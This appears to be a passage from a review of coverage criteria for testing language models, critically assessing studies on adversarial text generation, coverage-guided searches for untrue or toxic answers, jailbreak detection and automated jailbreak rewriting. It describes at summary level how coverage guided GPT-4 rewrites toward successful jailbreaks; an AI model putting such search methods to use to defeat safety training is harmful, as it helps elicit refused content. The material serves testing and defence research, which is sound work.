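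The count of 26 should be 25, because NLC+, the version of NLC that can only rise, was 0.479 on T5 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger set of copies. On translation and summarization, the expected order held in another 18 of 22 combinations.

These counts understate how well coverage reflected variety, because the expected order also requires the larger set of copies to have higher coverage than the smaller one, which mostly tests the effect of size. The original texts had higher coverage than the equal-sized set of copies in 30 of the 33 classification combinations. The other three were ties, with neuron coverage at 99% or more for both sets. The original texts also had higher coverage than the larger set of copies in 30 combinations, even though size favoured the copies.

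Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite for the older measures on images, where noisy copies of 100 pictures raised coverage more than 10,000 different pictures did. The kind of noise may explain the difference. Random noise can change every pixel, but a typo affects a few tokens, and averaging over the text dilutes its effect.

The category experiment compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. The two-category set had higher coverage than the one-category set of the same size in 31 combinations and equal coverage in the other two. Coverage is therefore usually lower when an entire category is missing, but Ren and colleagues didn't test smaller imbalances, such as a 70/30 split.

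Coverage might be more useful where the categories are unknown. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose a varied sample of unlabelled texts for people to label. They didn't test this, and a fair test would compare coverage with ways of choosing varied texts that take less computation, such as measuring how similar their wording is.

### Coverage as a guide to new errors

In the last experiment, a program generated 10,000 texts by altering 1,000 starting texts, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense. If an altered text changed the model's answer, the program saved it as adversarial. If the answer stayed the same but coverage rose, the program put it back in the queue for further changes. The baseline made random changes without measuring coverage.

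| Guide | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | n/a |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The abstract gives the gain from coverage guidance as 4.56%, while the introduction gives 3.35%. The 4.56 figure is correct, but it is in percentage points and applies only when the program uses all three criteria together. The 3.35 figure matches none of the published comparisons. The three criteria together produced 29% more adversarial texts, while the gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance.

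Coverage may not have caused the larger gains. The guided program returns altered texts to the queue, so changes can build up over several rounds, while the baseline seems to have altered only the original texts. A text with several changes is more likely to get a different answer, whatever its coverage. Using three criteria also returns more texts to the queue, because a rise in any of them is enough. If the changes alter the text's meaning, the new answer may be correct. A better baseline would return texts to the queue at random, at the same rate as the guided program.

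Even if the whole gain is real, it may not justify the time the combined guide takes. At the baseline's success rate, a tester could find 2,045 adversarial texts by generating about 12,900 random ones instead of 10,000. The combined guide took about 265 seconds on classification and 7,700 seconds on translation and summarization, but Ren and colleagues don't report how long random changes took, so their results don't show which method finds more errors per hour.

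*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested two Llama-2 models and Vicuna, a chat model, for untrue or toxic answers, and used a baseline that returned texts at random. Its nine criteria measure attention outputs, neuron activity and the model's uncertainty. The neuron criteria use neuron activity at each step of the answer instead of an average over tokens. One counts a neuron as covered if it passes a threshold at any step, and another requires this at several steps.

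On a set of factual questions, the any-step criterion had a success rate of 86% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, compared with 60% for random returns. Across all the criteria and four sets of prompts, the average rate was 76%, compared with 57% for the baselines, which included two methods designed to attack safety-trained models. On Vicuna, the criteria averaged 49% and the baselines 43%.

This is better evidence that coverage can guide a search towards ordinary failures. But a longer answer has more steps in which neurons can become active and more room for false statements. The any-step criterion may therefore work partly by favouring prompts that lead to long answers. Comparing answers of similar length would test this.

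The criteria were less consistent when Xie and colleagues used them to choose which existing prompts to test first. On Vicuna, the several-steps criterion had the lowest average error on all three sets of factual questions, but it did worse than random choice on prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

### Jailbreaks or unfamiliar prompts?

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested whether coverage distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary questions. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions, then added 500 paraphrases of those questions, 500 plainly worded harmful requests, or 500 jailbreak prompts. They measured neuron activity at the last token of each prompt, before the model began to answer. The table shows the relative increase in neuron coverage in the attention layers.

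| Model | Paraphrases added | Plain harmful requests added | Jailbreak prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Replacing 500 ordinary questions in Llama's test set, which kept the set the same size, raised coverage by 14.5% when the replacements were jailbreaks and lowered it by 4.9% when they were paraphrases, so test-set size doesn't explain the result. The choice of layer matters more. In Llama's feed-forward layers, jailbreaks and plain harmful requests both raised coverage by 2.8%.

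In the experiment, the jailbreak prompts activated neurons that ordinary questions had not. But jailbreaks often wrap a request in an elaborate template or role-play, so the wording is unusual whether or not the attack works. Two details suggest that unusual wording explains much of the effect. First, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B have no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, yet Pythia-12B had the largest increase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates may explain the gap in these two models. Second, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models as they generated the first ten tokens of their answers. If coverage were detecting harmful behaviour, one might expect the gap to grow once the model started to answer, though ten tokens may be too few to reach the harmful part.

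The same doubt applies to their jailbreak detector, a small network that uses the number of active neurons in each block. It separated jailbreaks from ordinary questions with an average accuracy of 93.6%. The tests didn't include harmless requests written in jailbreak templates, so they don't show whether the detector responds to attacks or just to unusual prompts.

Another of their experiments did count successful attacks. GPT-4 rewrote jailbreak prompts over five rounds, and the program chose the next prompts to rewrite either by coverage or at random. The fifth round reportedly produced 32 successes with coverage and 12 at random. However, the counts were already 6 and 2 in the first round, apparently before coverage could affect which prompts GPT-4 rewrote. These numbers are small, so the experiment needs repeating from many starting prompts.

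In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with harmful prompts and add harmless ones, which provides a useful control. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The table gives average relative increases on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests. The neuron column combines the five criteria that Zhou and colleagues used, and the last column combines six new criteria.

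| Prompts added | Neuron criteria | RACC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Paraphrases of harmful requests | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Harmless requests raised neuron-level coverage more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did. On a second collection, ORBench, harmless requests raised it by 43.3% and jailbreaks by 12.9%. Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary questions and found that harmful prompts raised coverage. Together, the two studies suggest that neuron coverage mostly rises with prompts of a kind the starting set lacks.

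### Coverage over learned features

RACC avoids this problem by measuring coverage over directions in a model's internal values instead of individual neurons. The program runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and records the values in its middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these values vary most. For a new prompt with internal values *h*, the activation of direction *v* is

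activation = *v* · (*h* − average of *h* over the 100 prompts)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In two dimensions, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* differs from the average by (5, 5), the activation is 3 + 4 = 7. The simplest RACC criterion is the share of directions whose activation exceeds a threshold (5 in the experiments) on at least one prompt.

This makes coverage far less sensitive to harmless requests, as intended, but detecting failures is harder than ignoring irrelevant prompts. In the closest comparison, successful jailbreaks raised RACC coverage by 7.7%, while further harmful requests from the same collection raised it by 5.8%. On Vicuna, both raised it by 7.6%. Wei and colleagues have therefore built a better measure of variety among harmful prompts, but there is only modest evidence that it responds to whether an attack succeeds.

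Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use learned features for a different purpose, to find gaps in training data. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in their study responded to questions about robbery and burglary, for example. A feature counts as active in a text if its highest value on any token exceeds a threshold. Another language model picks out the features relevant to the task, and coverage is

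feature coverage = relevant features active in the training examples ÷ relevant features active in a large reference collection

If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the training examples activate 150 of them, coverage is 75%. The program then generates examples for the missing 50.

Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the feature coverage of training sets for a detector of toxic requests and the detector's performance. Performance also rose with coverage when they kept the number of generated examples at 200, so size can't explain the whole relationship. This is stronger support for coverage than most of the neuron studies offer, but it concerns which examples to train on, and they didn't test whether inputs that activate new features are more likely to expose a fault.

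### Suspiciousness scores for language models

No published study appears to have scored a language model's neurons with the formulas that Eniser and colleagues used. The closest work on transformers uses other formulas. It includes RepTran, which was applied to vision models, and the neuron scores that Gu and colleagues tested on code-writing models.

The texts that Ren and colleagues created would suit such a study well. A tester could find starting texts that have both a harmless altered version and one that makes the model fail, then count how often each neuron is active on each version. Because the two versions would share a topic and nearly the same wording, a neuron could not look suspicious just because it responds to difficult texts. The tester would still have to match the number of edits between versions and then check the high scores by repair.

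The method would also need testing on newer models. The main experiments in these studies used open-weight models, because measuring neuron activity requires access to a model's internal values. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had at most 27 billion parameters. They mostly answered single prompts, whereas current models often work as agents through many steps. To apply the method to an agent, a tester would have to decide which of the thousands of tokens in a failed task to count.
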